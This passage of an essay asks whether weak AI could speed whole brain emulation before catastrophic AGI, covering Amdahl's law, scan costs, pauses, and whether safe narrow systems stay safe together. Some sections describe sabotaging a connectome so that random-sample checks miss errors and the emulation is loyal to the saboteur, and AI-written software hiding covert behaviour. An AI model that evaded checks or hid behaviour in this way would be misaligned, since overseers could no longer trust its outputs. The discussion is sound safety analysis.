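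The separability reply already allows for people to work out what is missing, as they did when they solved the oxytocin problem and found the worm's missing signals. One participant in the dialogue points out that AI would still help a good deal. If researchers now have to work out what they are missing a few times a week, faster tools for everything else might let them do it a few times a day.

This is the best reply, and it leaves the argument for separability intact, but it depends on how many such puzzles there are and how many people can work on them. Byrnes thinks the brain has at most hundreds to low thousands of distinct functional parts to understand. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 including neighbouring fields. If there were a thousand puzzles like the oxytocin pulse, each would get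 about five people.

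## How much time could weak AI save, and would it be enough?

However fast AI does its share of the work on emulation, the project still has to wait for the rest. Computer engineers have the same problem when they add processors to a machine and find that they can't share out some of the calculation. They estimate the benefit with Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. For a research programme, the law becomes

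remaining time = T × ((1 − f) + f/s)

where T is the time the programme would take without AI, f is the share of that time spent on work that AI can speed up, and s is how many times faster AI makes that work.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that emulation is 40 years away and that AI can do 40% of the work 100 times faster. Then the remaining time is

40 × (0.6 + 0.4/100) ≈ 24 years.

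AI has saved 16 years, but making the same AI faster would hardly help. Even if it did its 40% of the work instantly, the project would finish only two months earlier, because the other 60% would still take 24 years.

Saving 30 of the 40 years would require AI to do at least three quarters of the work, even if it worked instantly. An AI 100 times faster than people would have to do 76% of the work, and one ten times faster would have to do 83%. So the range of work AI can do matters much more than its speed. An AI that only traces neurons can't decide which experiment to try next, and one that could do both would be less clearly weak.

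Max Schons, who led the 2025 report on the state of brain emulation, expects AI to provide extraordinary acceleration in some places. But writing for Asimov Press in 2026, he doubts that these gains will multiply across dozens of interdependent steps. Many steps involve handling biological tissue, where chemistry and physics limit the pace, and some of the skills come only from years of laboratory practice. Amdahl's law supports his doubt. If a project has twenty steps of two years each, making one of them 100 times faster saves slightly less than two years.

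The law can also be too pessimistic, because it assumes that the list of steps is fixed, and AI may make a step unnecessary. One such step may be recording activity in living brains. According to Schons, the best optical methods record about a million neurons 20 times a second, or 20 million data points a second. Recording every neuron fast enough would take 14 billion data points a second for a mouse and 17.2 trillion for a human. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the report, estimates that such capabilities have grown roughly fivefold per decade since the 1980s. At that rate, it would be about 40 years before researchers could record a whole mouse brain and about 85 years before they could record a whole human brain.

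Nobody who hopes for emulation this century can wait for that, so Schons expects researchers to increasingly infer activity from the structure and molecules of dead tissue. He calls this approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored. A specialised system that learned to do this well would remove the longest wait in the project, but researchers would still need enough recordings to train it and check its inferences.

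### The critical path

Saving time on a step shortens a project only if the step is on the *critical path*, the longest chain of steps in which each has to wait for the one before. Suppose one team needs 15 years to develop scanning and tracing, while another, working at the same time, needs 25 years to learn how neurons behave and change with experience. Once both have finished, building and testing the emulation takes another 15 years, so the project takes 40 years. If AI cuts the first team's work to a month, the project still takes 40 years, because the second team still needs 25.

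*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo from 2026, estimates the critical path in an extreme case, where superintelligent AI already exists and helps as much as it can. Three things have to happen more or less in order:

1. Researchers work out the rules by which neurons respond and change. This takes 3 to 12 months, because neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature before anyone can experiment on them.
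2. They scan at least one mouse brain, emulate it and check its behaviour, which takes 2 to 4 months.
3. They prepare, image and reconstruct a human brain, which takes another 2 to 4 months. The chemical preparation alone takes several weeks, however many machines they have.

According to the memo, six months is very optimistic for the whole sequence, which could easily take more than a year. Building the microscopes doesn't add to this time, since factories can do it while the neurons are growing. These estimates are rough, and many were made with the help of an AI model.

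If these estimates are roughly right, the unavoidable physical waiting adds up to a year or two, so most of the decades in ordinary forecasts must go to other things, such as inventing methods, discovering what to measure, recovering from mistakes and finding money. A superintelligence could presumably speed up nearly all of that work. In the 40-year example, finishing in one year means speeding up at least 97.5% of the work. A weak AI can't do as many kinds of work, and nobody has measured what share it could speed up.

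Estimates for mapping the mouse connectome give some idea of how much time weak AI could save. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, estimated that mapping a whole mouse brain would take up to 17 years. Schons now thinks it could take about five. He credits three breakthroughs: expansion microscopy, which swells tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can show its fine structure; protein barcodes, which help to tell neurons apart; and PATHFINDER, Google's tracing system. Only PATHFINDER is an AI, so weak AI would account for only part of the saving of up to twelve years. That saving is also for one stage of brain emulation in one species, and it remains a forecast because the mouse map doesn't exist yet.

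### What a scan costs

Davidad worked out the cost of imaging a human brain during *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, using expansion microscopy and light-sheet microscopes. The human brain and spinal cord have a volume of about 1,400 cubic centimetres, and the method makes tissue 11 times larger in each direction:

1,400 cm³ × 11³ ≈ 1.9 m³.

A light-sheet microscope covers about 10⁻¹⁴ cubic metres a second, and ten years is about 3 × 10⁸ seconds, so the number of microscopes needed is

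1.9 / (10⁻¹⁴ × 3 × 10⁸) ≈ 600,000.

At $200,000 each, they cost $120 billion. This leaves out research and running costs, which davidad expected to be smaller.

He then repeated the calculation for synchrotron X-rays. A beamline needed about 600 seconds per cubic millimetre. If engineers made the beamline ten times faster, the expanded brain would take roughly 3,000 beamline-years, and 300 beamlines at $10 million each could finish it in ten years for $3 billion.

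The X-ray figure depends on several optimistic assumptions, including that the shapes of neurons reveal their proteins and that X-ray imaging works on expanded tissue. The first demonstration of such imaging came only with Collins (2026), *A First Step for Expansion X-Ray Microscopy*. A contractor expanded a sample of mouse cortex 18 times and stained it with gold, after which it shrank to about 8 times its original size. A laboratory X-ray microscope then showed the cell bodies as dark spots, but none of the fibres that connect them, probably because gold had settled all over the tissue and hid the smaller features.

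Collins used an ordinary laboratory machine, not a synchrotron. A synchrotron's far more powerful beam would destroy the swollen gel unless the sample were frozen, and nobody has shown that freezing works for expanded tissue. The imaging speed looks better. Collins gives up to half a cubic millimetre a minute for current synchrotron systems, five times davidad's starting figure. That speed would only have to double to reach the one davidad assumed.

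Foresight Institute's *Mapping the Human Brain with Expansion X-ray Microscopy* (2023) reports an even more hopeful estimate from a talk by Collins. He suggested that a single optimised beamline could image a human brain in about a year, some 3,000 times faster than in davidad's calculation. Collins assumed an expansion of only 4 times in each direction, so the volume to image is about a twentieth of that in davidad's calculation. Davidad thought this might give a rough connectome but wouldn't show the sizes of synapses precisely. The rest of the difference, a factor of about 150, depends on improvements to beamlines that engineers still have to make.

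Electron microscopy costs more, but researchers know that it works. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2024) compares several designs. The fastest costs $500,000 per machine, and at its projected speed one machine would take about 333,000 years to image a human brain. Finishing in ten years would take about 33,000 machines, for roughly $17 billion. The 2026 memo puts the cost of electron microscopy at about $100 billion, partly because it allows for machines that cost up to $10 million each.

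For expansion microscopy, the memo gives a far lower figure than davidad's. Scanning a human brain with the best existing preparation method and an ordinary microscope would take 900,000 microscope-years. Light-sheet microscopes are faster, but they don't yet resolve enough detail to trace every neuron. Combining their speed with the best preparation method would reduce the scan to about 16,000 microscope-years. The project could then finish in one year for about $4 billion, or in three to five years with fewer machines for about $1 billion. Measuring many proteins would cost more, because each extra round of staining requires imaging the brain again.

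Storage is expensive too. Collins and colleagues calculate that the raw images would fill 206 exabytes if each voxel is 18 nanometres across, which would cost about $2.3 billion to store on hard disks at 2023 prices. Zanichelli and colleagues expect at least a zettabyte, about five times as much, at a resolution of 10 nanometres. Compression could reduce both figures a good deal, especially if computers compress the images as they arrive.

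Correcting the tracing by hand would cost far more than any of these sums. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) scaled up the Wellcome Trust's estimate for the mouse and got $20 trillion to $59 trillion for a human brain. Proofreading accounts for over 97% of the mouse budget. The 2026 memo estimates that proofreading a human brain would take about 300 billion hours of work, based on an earlier project in which experts spent 3.5 hours on each neuron. A million people working full time would need about 150 years.

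Weak AI's clearest contribution is to proofreading. Schons reports that PATHFINDER cuts human proofreading about 80-fold. Even with the lowest estimate of the original cost, that would leave a bill of about $240 billion, so the software has to improve further, as Schons expects it to. His estimates of about $100 billion for the first human connectome and tens of billions for later ones assume that software will do practically all the proofreading. AI as narrow as Autoproof could therefore make a human connectome affordable for a rich country, when otherwise no country could afford one.

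### When money is the limit

Once software does the proofreading, most of the remaining cost is for microscopes, chemicals, storage and staff. A smarter AI might design a cheaper microscope, but a government could also just buy existing ones.

Nobody is currently spending on that scale. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* estimates that the world has spent about $0.5 billion a year on basic neuroscience over the past 20 years. If all of that went to the first human connectome, it would take 200 years to pay for one costing $100 billion and eight years for one costing $4 billion. A $20,000 grant paid for the entire X-ray experiment on mouse cortex. By contrast, the 2026 memo notes that hundreds of billions of dollars are going into AI. Its author thinks that spending on that scale would bring emulation meaningfully closer, but doesn't expect it to happen before AGI.

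If $200 billion and the software of 2026 would bring emulation forward by twenty years, then a lack of money, rather than of intelligence, is holding the project back, and it doesn't need a stronger AI. If emulation that early would be decisive, Yudkowsky would be wrong about what people can do by themselves, not about what weak AI can do.

Money probably can't buy that much, though. Even with a thousand laboratories, neurons in a dish would still take months to mature. Money can also pay for experiments before anyone knows how many are necessary. For example, researchers could learn how neurons change with experience by growing neurons of known types, stimulating them and then examining their molecules. The memo estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows which number of measurements is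 closer to what an emulation needs.

Rushing can also waste money. In the dialogue with davidad, Anders Sandberg pointed out that a faster project requires fewer years of salaries but is more likely to start before researchers know what they have to measure. Scanning destroys the brain, so if they failed to measure an important protein, they would have to start again with another brain.

Money is the main limit on scanning, so extra funding would shorten it much more reliably than it would shorten the work of turning the scan into a working mind. Funding would help with that work too, but the main limit there is lack of knowledge.

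### When would emulation arrive, and when would AGI?

Published dates for emulation are hard to compare because they refer to different achievements.

- In 2023, davidad described a plan that might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding.
- In 2026, Schons gave the late 2040s for the first convincing emulation of a human brain, on the condition that researchers first succeed with an animal that has fewer than a million neurons. He allows for a delay of another 20 to 50 years. He also expects the first emulation to combine data from many brains, so it wouldn't be a copy of any particular person.
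- The 2026 memo's author finds that expert forecasts start in the mid-2040s, and that they generally mean simulating a brain for a few seconds.
- AISafety.info's *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* reports that Sandberg's median date for the necessary technology is 2064, and that Robin Hanson expects it within a century.

The proposal needs a copy of a specific, trusted researcher that can learn and work for years, and none of these dates clearly refers to that. Such a copy would probably come later than a generic model that runs for a few seconds.

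Forecasts and definitions of de novo AGI vary just as much. The memo's author means AI that could transform the economy by doing intellectual work for roughly what people charge, or less. In 2026 the author expected this within 20 years, probably within 5 to 10, and saw essentially no overlap with the dates for emulation. According to AISafety.info, many researchers expect AGI before 2050 or even 2030, while some think it could take more than a century. As of 2024, Hanson was one of the few who still thought emulated people would arrive before other forms of cheap AGI.

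The deadline for emulation depends on when somebody could build a *catastrophic* AGI, which may not be the date that AGI forecasts predict. An AI that does most office work cheaply might not be able to overpower humanity, while an AI that is poor at half of all office jobs might be dangerous if it is good enough at the other half. AGI forecasts are still the best available guide to the deadline, but they could be wrong by years in either direction.

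Suppose the deadline is 2036, ten years after the memo. If emulation would otherwise arrive in 2048, weak AI has to cut 22 years to 10. By Amdahl's law, it would then have to take over at least 55% of the work on the critical path. That share rises to 76% if emulation would otherwise arrive in 2068, and to 86% if it would arrive in 2098. These figures assume that AI does its part instantly. Schons's dates also already allow for help from AI, so these savings would have to come on top of what he expects.

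Emulation also has to arrive early enough for the emulated people to do their work, and how early depends on how fast they run. The same memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, estimates that one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 of the AI chips that were standard a few years ago and would run at no more than about five times human speed. For each 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, the chips have to update every neuron and then exchange results before any can continue, and adding chips doesn't remove the delay in sending signals between them.

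If that is right, a century of thought would take 20 years. The memo's author projects that 1% of the world's AI chips at the end of 2027 could run about 50 emulations. At five times human speed, they would do 250 researcher-years of work in a year, compared with 10,000 for the team of 100 at 100 times human speed. Emulations might run much faster with simpler neuron models or purpose-built chips. But on present hardware, an emulated team would need six years to do 30 years of research, so it would have to start by 2030 to meet a 2036 deadline.

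Work on emulation could even bring the deadline closer if, as Salamon worried, it also speeds up brain-like AI. AISafety.info considers this likely and compares it to early aviation, where someone close to building a working mechanical bird could have used what they learned to build a fixed-wing aeroplane. The 2026 memo estimates that $100 million spent on emulation would speed up AGI by only about a day, based on how little neuroscience has contributed to recent AI. That may be about right for ordinary spending, but it would be too low if one discovery about the brain turned out to be very useful to AI developers.

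### What would a pause change?

A pause in AI development postpones the deadline rather than making emulation arrive sooner. In the 40-year example, a 16-year pause helps as much as the 16 years weak AI saves. A project can also benefit from both.

A pause may not last long enough. In a September 2026 essay about slowing AI progress, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, mentions an "extra year or two". That much time could be very valuable for testing an AI system or improving security, but it is less than a tenth of what an emulation project with 24 years left would need. Two years would be enough only if a superintelligent AI, rather than a weak one, did the remaining research, as in the memo's extreme case.

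A much longer pause might collapse before emulation is ready. If the chance of collapse is 5% each year, the pause has a 13% chance of lasting 40 years and a 29% chance of lasting 24. So by shortening the project from 40 years to 24, weak AI would more than double the chance that emulation arrives in time.

How much AI helps depends on how fragile the pause is. The 2026 memo makes this point with a simple model in which the pause has a constant rate of collapse, h. For the 40-year example, the increase in the chance of success is

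e^(−24h) − e^(−40h).

The first term is the chance that the pause lasts long enough with AI's help, and the second is the chance that it does without. Both chances are close to 1 if the pause is very stable and close to 0 if it is very fragile, so the time saved hardly matters in either case. AI adds the most, 19 percentage points, when pauses last about 31 years on average. It adds practically nothing when they last two years on average.

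The memo applies the model to a different case, in which AGI already exists, a worldwide moratorium stops further development, and people use the AI they have to build emulations within a year. It concludes that spending $100 million on emulation research beforehand would bring emulation forward by only about 0.3 months and raise the chance of success by less than 1%. The author puts the chance that such a moratorium holds and emulations have a real use, both together, at about 1%. That number is a guess, but the reasoning behind it is sound. Without a moratorium, emulations would probably arrive after much stronger AI and have little influence on what happens.

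The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, once hoped to do without a long pause. In 2017, it expected AGI to arrive before any other technology that could end the period of acute risk, and it planned for a careful project to build an aligned AGI with the fewest abilities needed to end that period. MIRI changed its strategy in 2023 and now wants the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand such systems far better and can keep them secure. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares think humanity should use the time to make people more intelligent, for instance by uploading them, and leave alignment to those smarter people.

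So Yudkowsky doesn't reject emulation. In his view it belongs after a halt, where it doesn't have to beat AGI to the finish.

Whether weak AI could help during the halt depends on what the halt allows. Yudkowsky's March 2023 TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on new large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. If he could write the laws freely, he "might" make one exception, for AI trained only to solve problems in biology and biotechnology. Such an AI could not be trained on internet text or reach the level where it starts to talk or plan. He would give up even this exception if it complicated the ban.

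The exception fits much of the work on emulation well. Networks that trace neurons or estimate a synapse's strength from its shape learn from microscope images and can't talk or plan. A system that chooses what to image next does plan in a loose sense, so somebody would have to decide whether it qualifies. Language models that proofread connectomes and general agents that run laboratories would not qualify. In terms of Amdahl's law, the exception would leave s high but limit f to the work that specialised systems can do.

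It isn't a perfect test of weakness, since a system that designs viruses could learn from biological data alone and never produce any text. The rules for a halt might also hinder emulation. If governments enforced the halt by limiting large collections of AI chips, they would have to let an emulation project use tens of thousands of chips and make sure that nobody used them to train a new AI.

Suppose governments managed all of this. Biology AI might then bring emulation forward by many years, and those years could be decisive if the halt was eventually going to fail. But the halt would be what prevented a catastrophic AI in the meantime, and people would have agreed to it and enforced it without biology AI's help.

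## Does dividing the work among weak systems keep it safe?

The separability reply assumes that if each AI in an emulation project is too weak to cause a catastrophe, then all of them together are too weak as well, but this doesn't necessarily follow. Two household chemicals can each be safe to store and still produce a poisonous gas when mixed. People have argued for years about whether limited AI systems can be combined into a powerful system that stays safe, though mostly in the context of projects much more ambitious than brain emulation.

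### Many bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) argues that a large collection of AI services, each with a bounded task, could give people everything they want from a superintelligent agent. One of his examples is a superb translation system, which might contain a great deal of knowledge about history, psychology and chemistry because all of it helps with difficult texts. But its task is only to turn one text into another. Work on anything else would make it less efficient, so Drexler expects training to discourage such work.

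Drexler also discusses biomedical research, the closest of his examples to brain emulation. Other writers had imagined a superintelligent agent that is told to cure cancer and then steals resources and kidnaps people to experiment on. Drexler thinks developers are unlikely to build such an agent, because medical research involves many different tasks that they would automate separately. These include inventing techniques, running experiments, modelling cells and deciding which projects to fund. The law already requires people to approve many experiments and treatments, and AI could help them by describing the likely consequences of each plan.

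However, many of Drexler's services would be superintelligent at their tasks. He relies on the limits of those tasks for safety, not on a lack of ability. He accepts that a collection able to provide any service could also build a dangerous general agent. He also warns that connected services might begin to behave like an agent that nobody intended to build, and says that researchers need to study how to prevent this. An emulation project is in a better position because it needs only a few services, which people can develop themselves, and none of them has to be able to create new AI systems.

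### Small questions and large answers

Factored cognition, which davidad hoped might make emulations without memory useful, applies a similar idea to thinking. It is the hypothesis that people can solve a hard problem in small, separate pieces. Paul Christiano's plan for training safe AI relies on this hypothesis. The plan starts with an agent that has good intentions but isn't very capable. Many copies work on a question together, each for no more than a day, and should do better than one copy could alone. Developers then train a new agent to imitate the whole group, make many copies of that agent, and repeat the process.

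In 2018, Yudkowsky published a criticism of the plan. As a test case, he imagined that each copy starts the day knowing only arithmetic and is clever enough to learn algebra by the evening. He asked how a group of such copies could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that depends on calculus.

Perhaps the copies would never solve the problem, because no copy lasts long enough to understand it. Yudkowsky wasn't sure that any number of people with an IQ of 90 who each lived for one day would ever invent the wheel. Or perhaps the copies would pass symbols around by following rules that amount to a program that understands calculus. The group would then have the ability, but the copies wouldn't know what the program was doing, so they couldn't control it, however good their intentions.

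Yudkowsky called the second arrangement a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. In it, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese messages fluently by following written rules. Even if the room as a whole understands Chinese, the man can't use that understanding to order the dishes he likes.

Christiano replied that he had never claimed that aligned parts automatically make an aligned whole. In his view, AI becomes dangerous when something inside it optimises for the wrong thing. He wanted to start with weak agents that don't do this, and combine them in ways that add ability without introducing harmful optimisation. He agreed that if well-meaning agents together optimised for something harmful, the plan would not have solved the original problem. He thought the real disagreement was about how far people can divide up intellectual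 work, and suggested testing this on simple, concrete tasks.

Some work looks very hard to divide. Claude Shannon invented the concept of information entropy in 1948 to measure how much information a message carries. Before then, nobody could have written a list of smaller questions whose answers would add up to that concept. A good way to divide such a problem may exist, but finding it could be as hard as solving the problem. The oxytocin pulses were a puzzle of this kind. Researchers didn't know what to measure until they suspected that the neurons were releasing chemicals from their dendrites. After that, they could divide the remaining work into measurements.

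Tracing is easy to divide because the tissue comes in pieces. A copy of a physicist's mind would be powerful, but the narrow systems that helped make it still couldn't do physics, even if someone connected them all. Yudkowsky's dilemma therefore matters little for tracing, since the combined tools never gain the dangerous ability. But it applies in full to any part of the project that requires new discoveries.

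### Who coordinates the work?

Dividing the work creates another task, c, which is to choose the subproblems, combine the results and notice when the plan is failing. The separability reply holds only if people do c themselves or u(c) < d, meaning that an AI too weak to be dangerous can do it.

If people coordinate the systems, the systems can stay weak, but the project can move only as fast as people decide what to do next. If an AI does all the coordinating, it has to understand what the project is for, judge which lines of research will succeed, move money and machines between them, and make a new plan when the old one fails. Dividing the work was meant to avoid building an AI that can plan this broadly. The coordinator would also be able to use all the specialised systems.

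Drexler points out that managing a complex task has little in common with doing it. Running a chemical plant, for example, requires only limited knowledge of organic chemistry. So an AI could perhaps coordinate an emulation project without knowing much biology. This is plausible but not very reassuring, because a coordinator is worrying for its skill at planning and at getting others to carry out its plans.

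Drexler also argues that human control need not slow research down. People can set objectives and watch for trouble without taking part in every step. They could also ask an AI for a set of excellent options and choose among them, which might take only a few minutes. His argument about setting objectives and watching for trouble concerns basic AI research, though, and he says that work with direct effects on the world raises different concerns. A laboratory that handles tissue and orders chemicals has such effects. Choosing from a list keeps people in charge, but an AI that can draw up excellent plans is as good a planner as one that carries them out, so it isn't passively safe, though it may be well controlled.

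There are many arrangements between these extremes. The most limited is an AI that schedules experiments within a fixed plan. People decide which experiments to run, how long each takes and which have to come before others. The AI chooses a start time sᵢ for each experiment i, so that the last one finishes as early as possible:

minimise the largest value of sᵢ + pᵢ,
with sⱼ ≥ sᵢ + pᵢ whenever experiment i has to come before experiment j.

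Here pᵢ is the length of experiment i, and no machine may run two experiments at once. Factories and airlines have used software for similar problems for decades. The scheduler can't add an experiment or change the purpose of one, so the worst it can do is waste time. It would still be a weak AI even if its schedules were perfect.

A more useful AI could use the results so far to choose each new experiment from a list of, say, 1,000 that people have approved. It could do no more harm than the worst possible sequence of experiments on the list. People can check the list before they switch the AI on, but they need to consider combinations of experiments as well as each one alone.

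An AI that can propose its own experiments can help when nothing on the menu fits, but it must understand biology broadly enough to invent them. Even if a biologist has to approve each experiment, safety then depends mainly on the biologist's ability to see what it would do. A biologist who receives 200 proposals a day will soon approve most of them without much thought. If the AI can also change the project's goals and order its own supplies, it has become a general agent, and dividing the work no longer provides much safety.

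Weak AI can therefore do a good deal of coordination as long as people write the options. It can't work out what to do when something happens that the plan doesn't cover. In Anders Sandberg's example, a simulation disagrees with the living tissue and no known kind of error explains why. A scheduler or a menu can't help with that, so the laboratory has to wait for somebody to have an idea. In a young science this would happen often. A project racing to meet a deadline would be tempted to let the AI write its own proposals, because everyone can see how long the delays are but nobody can see how much safety they add.

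### When safe parts combine badly

Human coordinators don't solve every problem, because systems that are safe separately can be dangerous together. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a very short proof. It treats an AI system as a set of capabilities, with rules of the form "anyone who has all of these can also get that". Write cl(A) for everything that somebody can reach by starting from the set A and applying the rules. Suppose there is a single rule, which is that u₁ and u₂ together give the forbidden capability f. Then

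cl({u₁}) = {u₁},  cl({u₂}) = {u₂},  cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}.

An agent with only u₁ can't reach f, and neither can an agent with only u₂, but together they can. An inspector who examined each agent separately would pass both.

Spera says that the counterexample is deliberately minimal and that security researchers have known about the phenomenon for decades. The paper also examines 900 records of AI systems using several tools, and 42.6% of them contain steps that need more than one thing at once, so such dependencies are evidently common. The figure doesn't measure how often they lead to harm, because it counts any step with joint requirements. Most of those steps are harmless, such as booking a flight, which needs both a price and a visa check.

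An emulation laboratory could easily contain such a pair. One system might design molecules that stick to particular proteins to make them visible under a microscope, while another runs the robots that make chemicals. The designs are harmless if nobody makes them, and the robots alone make only what people already know how to make. Connected, the two systems can produce new substances, some of which might be dangerous. Under Spera's framework, a group of agents is unsafe exactly when its combined capabilities contain one of the smallest sets that lead to something forbidden. But applying this test requires knowing what each combination of capabilities makes possible, and nobody has a complete list of what a given set of biological tools can do.

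*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) shows why a list of approved agents can't determine which pairs are safe. Suppose an inspector wants a list such that a pair is safe exactly when both agents are on it. Agents α₁ and β₁ do something harmful together, and so do α₂ and β₂, but the mixed pairs are safe. All four agents must then be on the list, because α₁ is safe with β₂ and α₂ is safe with β₁. But that means the list also approves the harmful pair α₁ and β₁. A monitor that could read everything the agents read would turn this into a problem about a single system. However, the paper notes that agents often belong to different parties, each with its own safety measures. An emulation project could install such a monitor in its own laboratory, but could hardly impose one on all its suppliers.

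*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper on language models that work in groups, reports that a group's conclusions can change dramatically with the order in which the models contribute, and that early judgements spread through the group whether or not they are correct. Some groups also satisfied a measure of fairness by giving up on the task. According to *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), a model can assist a harmful project through steps that are each permissible, such as explaining how a system works, interpreting its logs or adapting existing code. Any of these steps might remove the project's last obstacle. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) attributes such problems to safety methods that govern how one model responds to one input, rather than how several models behave together.

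These works establish that safe members don't guarantee a safe collection, but not that a collection of narrow systems is likely to cause a catastrophe. The groups of language models also differ importantly from the systems that an emulation needs most, because language models can exchange any message. A tracing network receives images and returns labels, so it can't persuade another system to do anything.

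A weak system can still pass its mistakes on to the next one. If it joins two neurons by accident, the next system will estimate the synapses of a cell that doesn't exist. A third system may then adjust other values until the imaginary cell seems to behave properly, which will make the mistake very hard to find. Sandberg and Bostrom's advice to test at every step is a good defence. Such a mistake mainly endangers the emulation, and would endanger others only if people gave the damaged emulation power.

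So the separability reply needs a stronger condition than u(aᵢ) < d for each task. Everything the systems can do together, with the equipment they control, must stay below the danger level. Narrow systems with fixed inputs and outputs probably meet this condition if people connect them sensibly. A team of general agents that can message one another, run code and order supplies might not, even if each agent would be safe alone.

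### Can people check the results?

People who coordinate weak systems still have to recognize wrong results. In point 30 of his list, Yudkowsky argues that no AI output can both save the world and be simple enough for people to check before they use it. He reasons that if people can't carry out a pivotal act today, an AI that plans one must have worked out something about the world that they don't know, so they can't predict everything its plan will do. He adds that if they did understand the plan completely, the AI would have to be much weaker than they are in that field.

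A commenter in the forum thread *Feature request for the Nonlinear Library* takes the opposite view, arguing that people could hide most facts about physics and human biology from a narrow AI and use only the solutions they can verify or test. An emulation project can't hide human biology from all its systems, although a tracing network needs to know very little of it. Testing solutions is the more useful suggestion, since checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. For example, someone who could never factor a 300-digit number can check two proposed factors by multiplying them.

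A traced neuron is close to this ideal. The AI's output is a claim about an object that already exists, not a plan for people to follow. An expert can look at the same images and, if they are clear, settle whether two segments belong to the same cell. If they are blurred, the expert can still mark the case as undecided or ask for a sharper image. Point 30 fails here because a patient person could see everything the network detects about the neuron.

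Patience is the difficulty, since nobody can inspect a whole human brain this way. People have to check a random sample. If a share p of the synapses in the map is wrong, the chance that n random checks find no error is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the error rate were 0.03%, experts who checked 10,000 randomly chosen synapses would have about a 5% chance of finding no errors. So if they find none, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.03%. In a brain with 100 trillion synapses, that still allows 30 billion errors, or roughly one for every three neurons.

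Thirty billion sounds disastrous but may not be. The rate would be about 600 times lower than in the male fly's map, where some 18% of the synapses that the software marked were wrong. Living brains also gain and lose synapses all the time, and people remain themselves. If the errors fell at random, they would probably do little more than add some noise. (The calculation also assumes that experts always recognise an error when they see one. If they miss half, the bound rises to 0.06%.)

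### Errors in the wrong places

The sample limits how many errors there are, but it doesn't limit how much damage they do. If N is the number of synapses and h is the average harm from getting one wrong, then random errors do a total harm of about

N × p × h.

Someone who placed the errors deliberately would choose synapses that matter more than average. Suppose a saboteur alters one million synapses, or one in every 100 million in the brain, in the circuits a person uses to decide whom to trust. A random sample of 10,000 synapses would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of including any of them, and experts would need to check about 300 million for a 95% chance of finding one. Until then, the map would look excellent, and the emulation might be loyal to the saboteur.

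A small tracing network couldn't do this. Autoproof, for example, has no information about where in the brain its tiny cube of tissue comes from or what the synapses in it do for the person. A general agent managing the whole map might be able to find out. Random checks are therefore much better evidence when the AI is weak, which is one of the best reasons to use weak AI even where a stronger system would make fewer mistakes.

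Dividing the work among weak systems doesn't protect the map from people. A saboteur could alter the map once it is finished or tamper with the training data. The project could keep protected copies of the original images and have a separate team retrace the most sensitive regions with different software. Differences between the two tracings would show where to check for tampering.

Unintentional errors can also be concentrated where a sample would catch few of them. A network might fail every time on one rare type of thin axon. If that type's synapses make up 0.01% of the total, a sample of 10,000 would include only about one of them. Experts could instead sample each type of neuron separately. With 1,000 types and 10,000 checks for each, they would need ten million checks. At a minute per check, this is about 83 years of work for one person, or one year for a team of 83. A project that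 costs billions of dollars could afford this, but separate sampling works only for types that are already known.

### Microscopes and models

Engineers can check an AI's design for a microscope by building it, imaging tissue they have already mapped with a slower method, and comparing the results. This test shows how sharp and fast the microscope is, and how much it damages that kind of tissue. If the design uses ordinary optics, they can also see why it works. In Yudkowsky's example, someone in the thirteenth century could read every detail of an air conditioner's plans and still not understand why the air comes out cold. A microscope that worked for reasons no physicist could explain would call for much more caution.

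Good performance doesn't show that a machine does only what its makers want. In his criticism of Christiano's plan, Yudkowsky describes a program that solves Rubik's cubes. Anyone can test whether it solves them, but it is much harder to rule out that it also manipulates the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. AI-written software for a microscope could contain similar hidden behavior. The project can avoid much of this risk by using the AI's optical design but having people write the control software, and by keeping the microscope off the internet.

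A model that predicts brain activity is harder to check. Good results on new recordings and in stimulation experiments show only that it is accurate under conditions like those tested, over about the same length of time.

The length of the test matters because an emulated researcher would have to think for years. Suppose that a fault in the model makes certain synapses grow 0.01% too strong every hour. No one would notice this in an hour-long experiment. After a year, or 8,760 hours, the synapses would be

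1.0001⁸⁷⁶⁰ ≈ 2.4

times as strong as they should be. Researchers have a better chance of finding such a fault if the model consists of separate rules for each type of synapse, since they can compare each rule with measurements of real synapses over days or weeks. If the model is one enormous network, they can only watch what it does.

### Testing a finished emulation

Conversation alone is a poor test of whether a completed emulation is faithful, since even a language model trained on the person's diary might convince their family. Better tests would use information that the emulation's builders did not have. For example, before the scan, the volunteer could write down some private memories that are recorded nowhere else and seal the list. If the emulation recalled them, it must have got them from the brain.

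Sandberg and Bostrom's suggestion that the model's error should be smaller than the brain's own noise could also become a test. People don't respond in exactly the same way twice. The volunteer could work through two matched sets of problems several months apart, and researchers could measure the typical difference D(P, P) between the two performances. Later, the emulation would work through similar problems, and they would measure its difference from the volunteer, D(E, P). It would pass if

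D(E, P) ≤ D(P, P) + a small tolerance.

The problems should include difficult judgements and long research projects as well as quick questions. Other tests should check whether the emulation can learn a new subject about as fast as the volunteer did.

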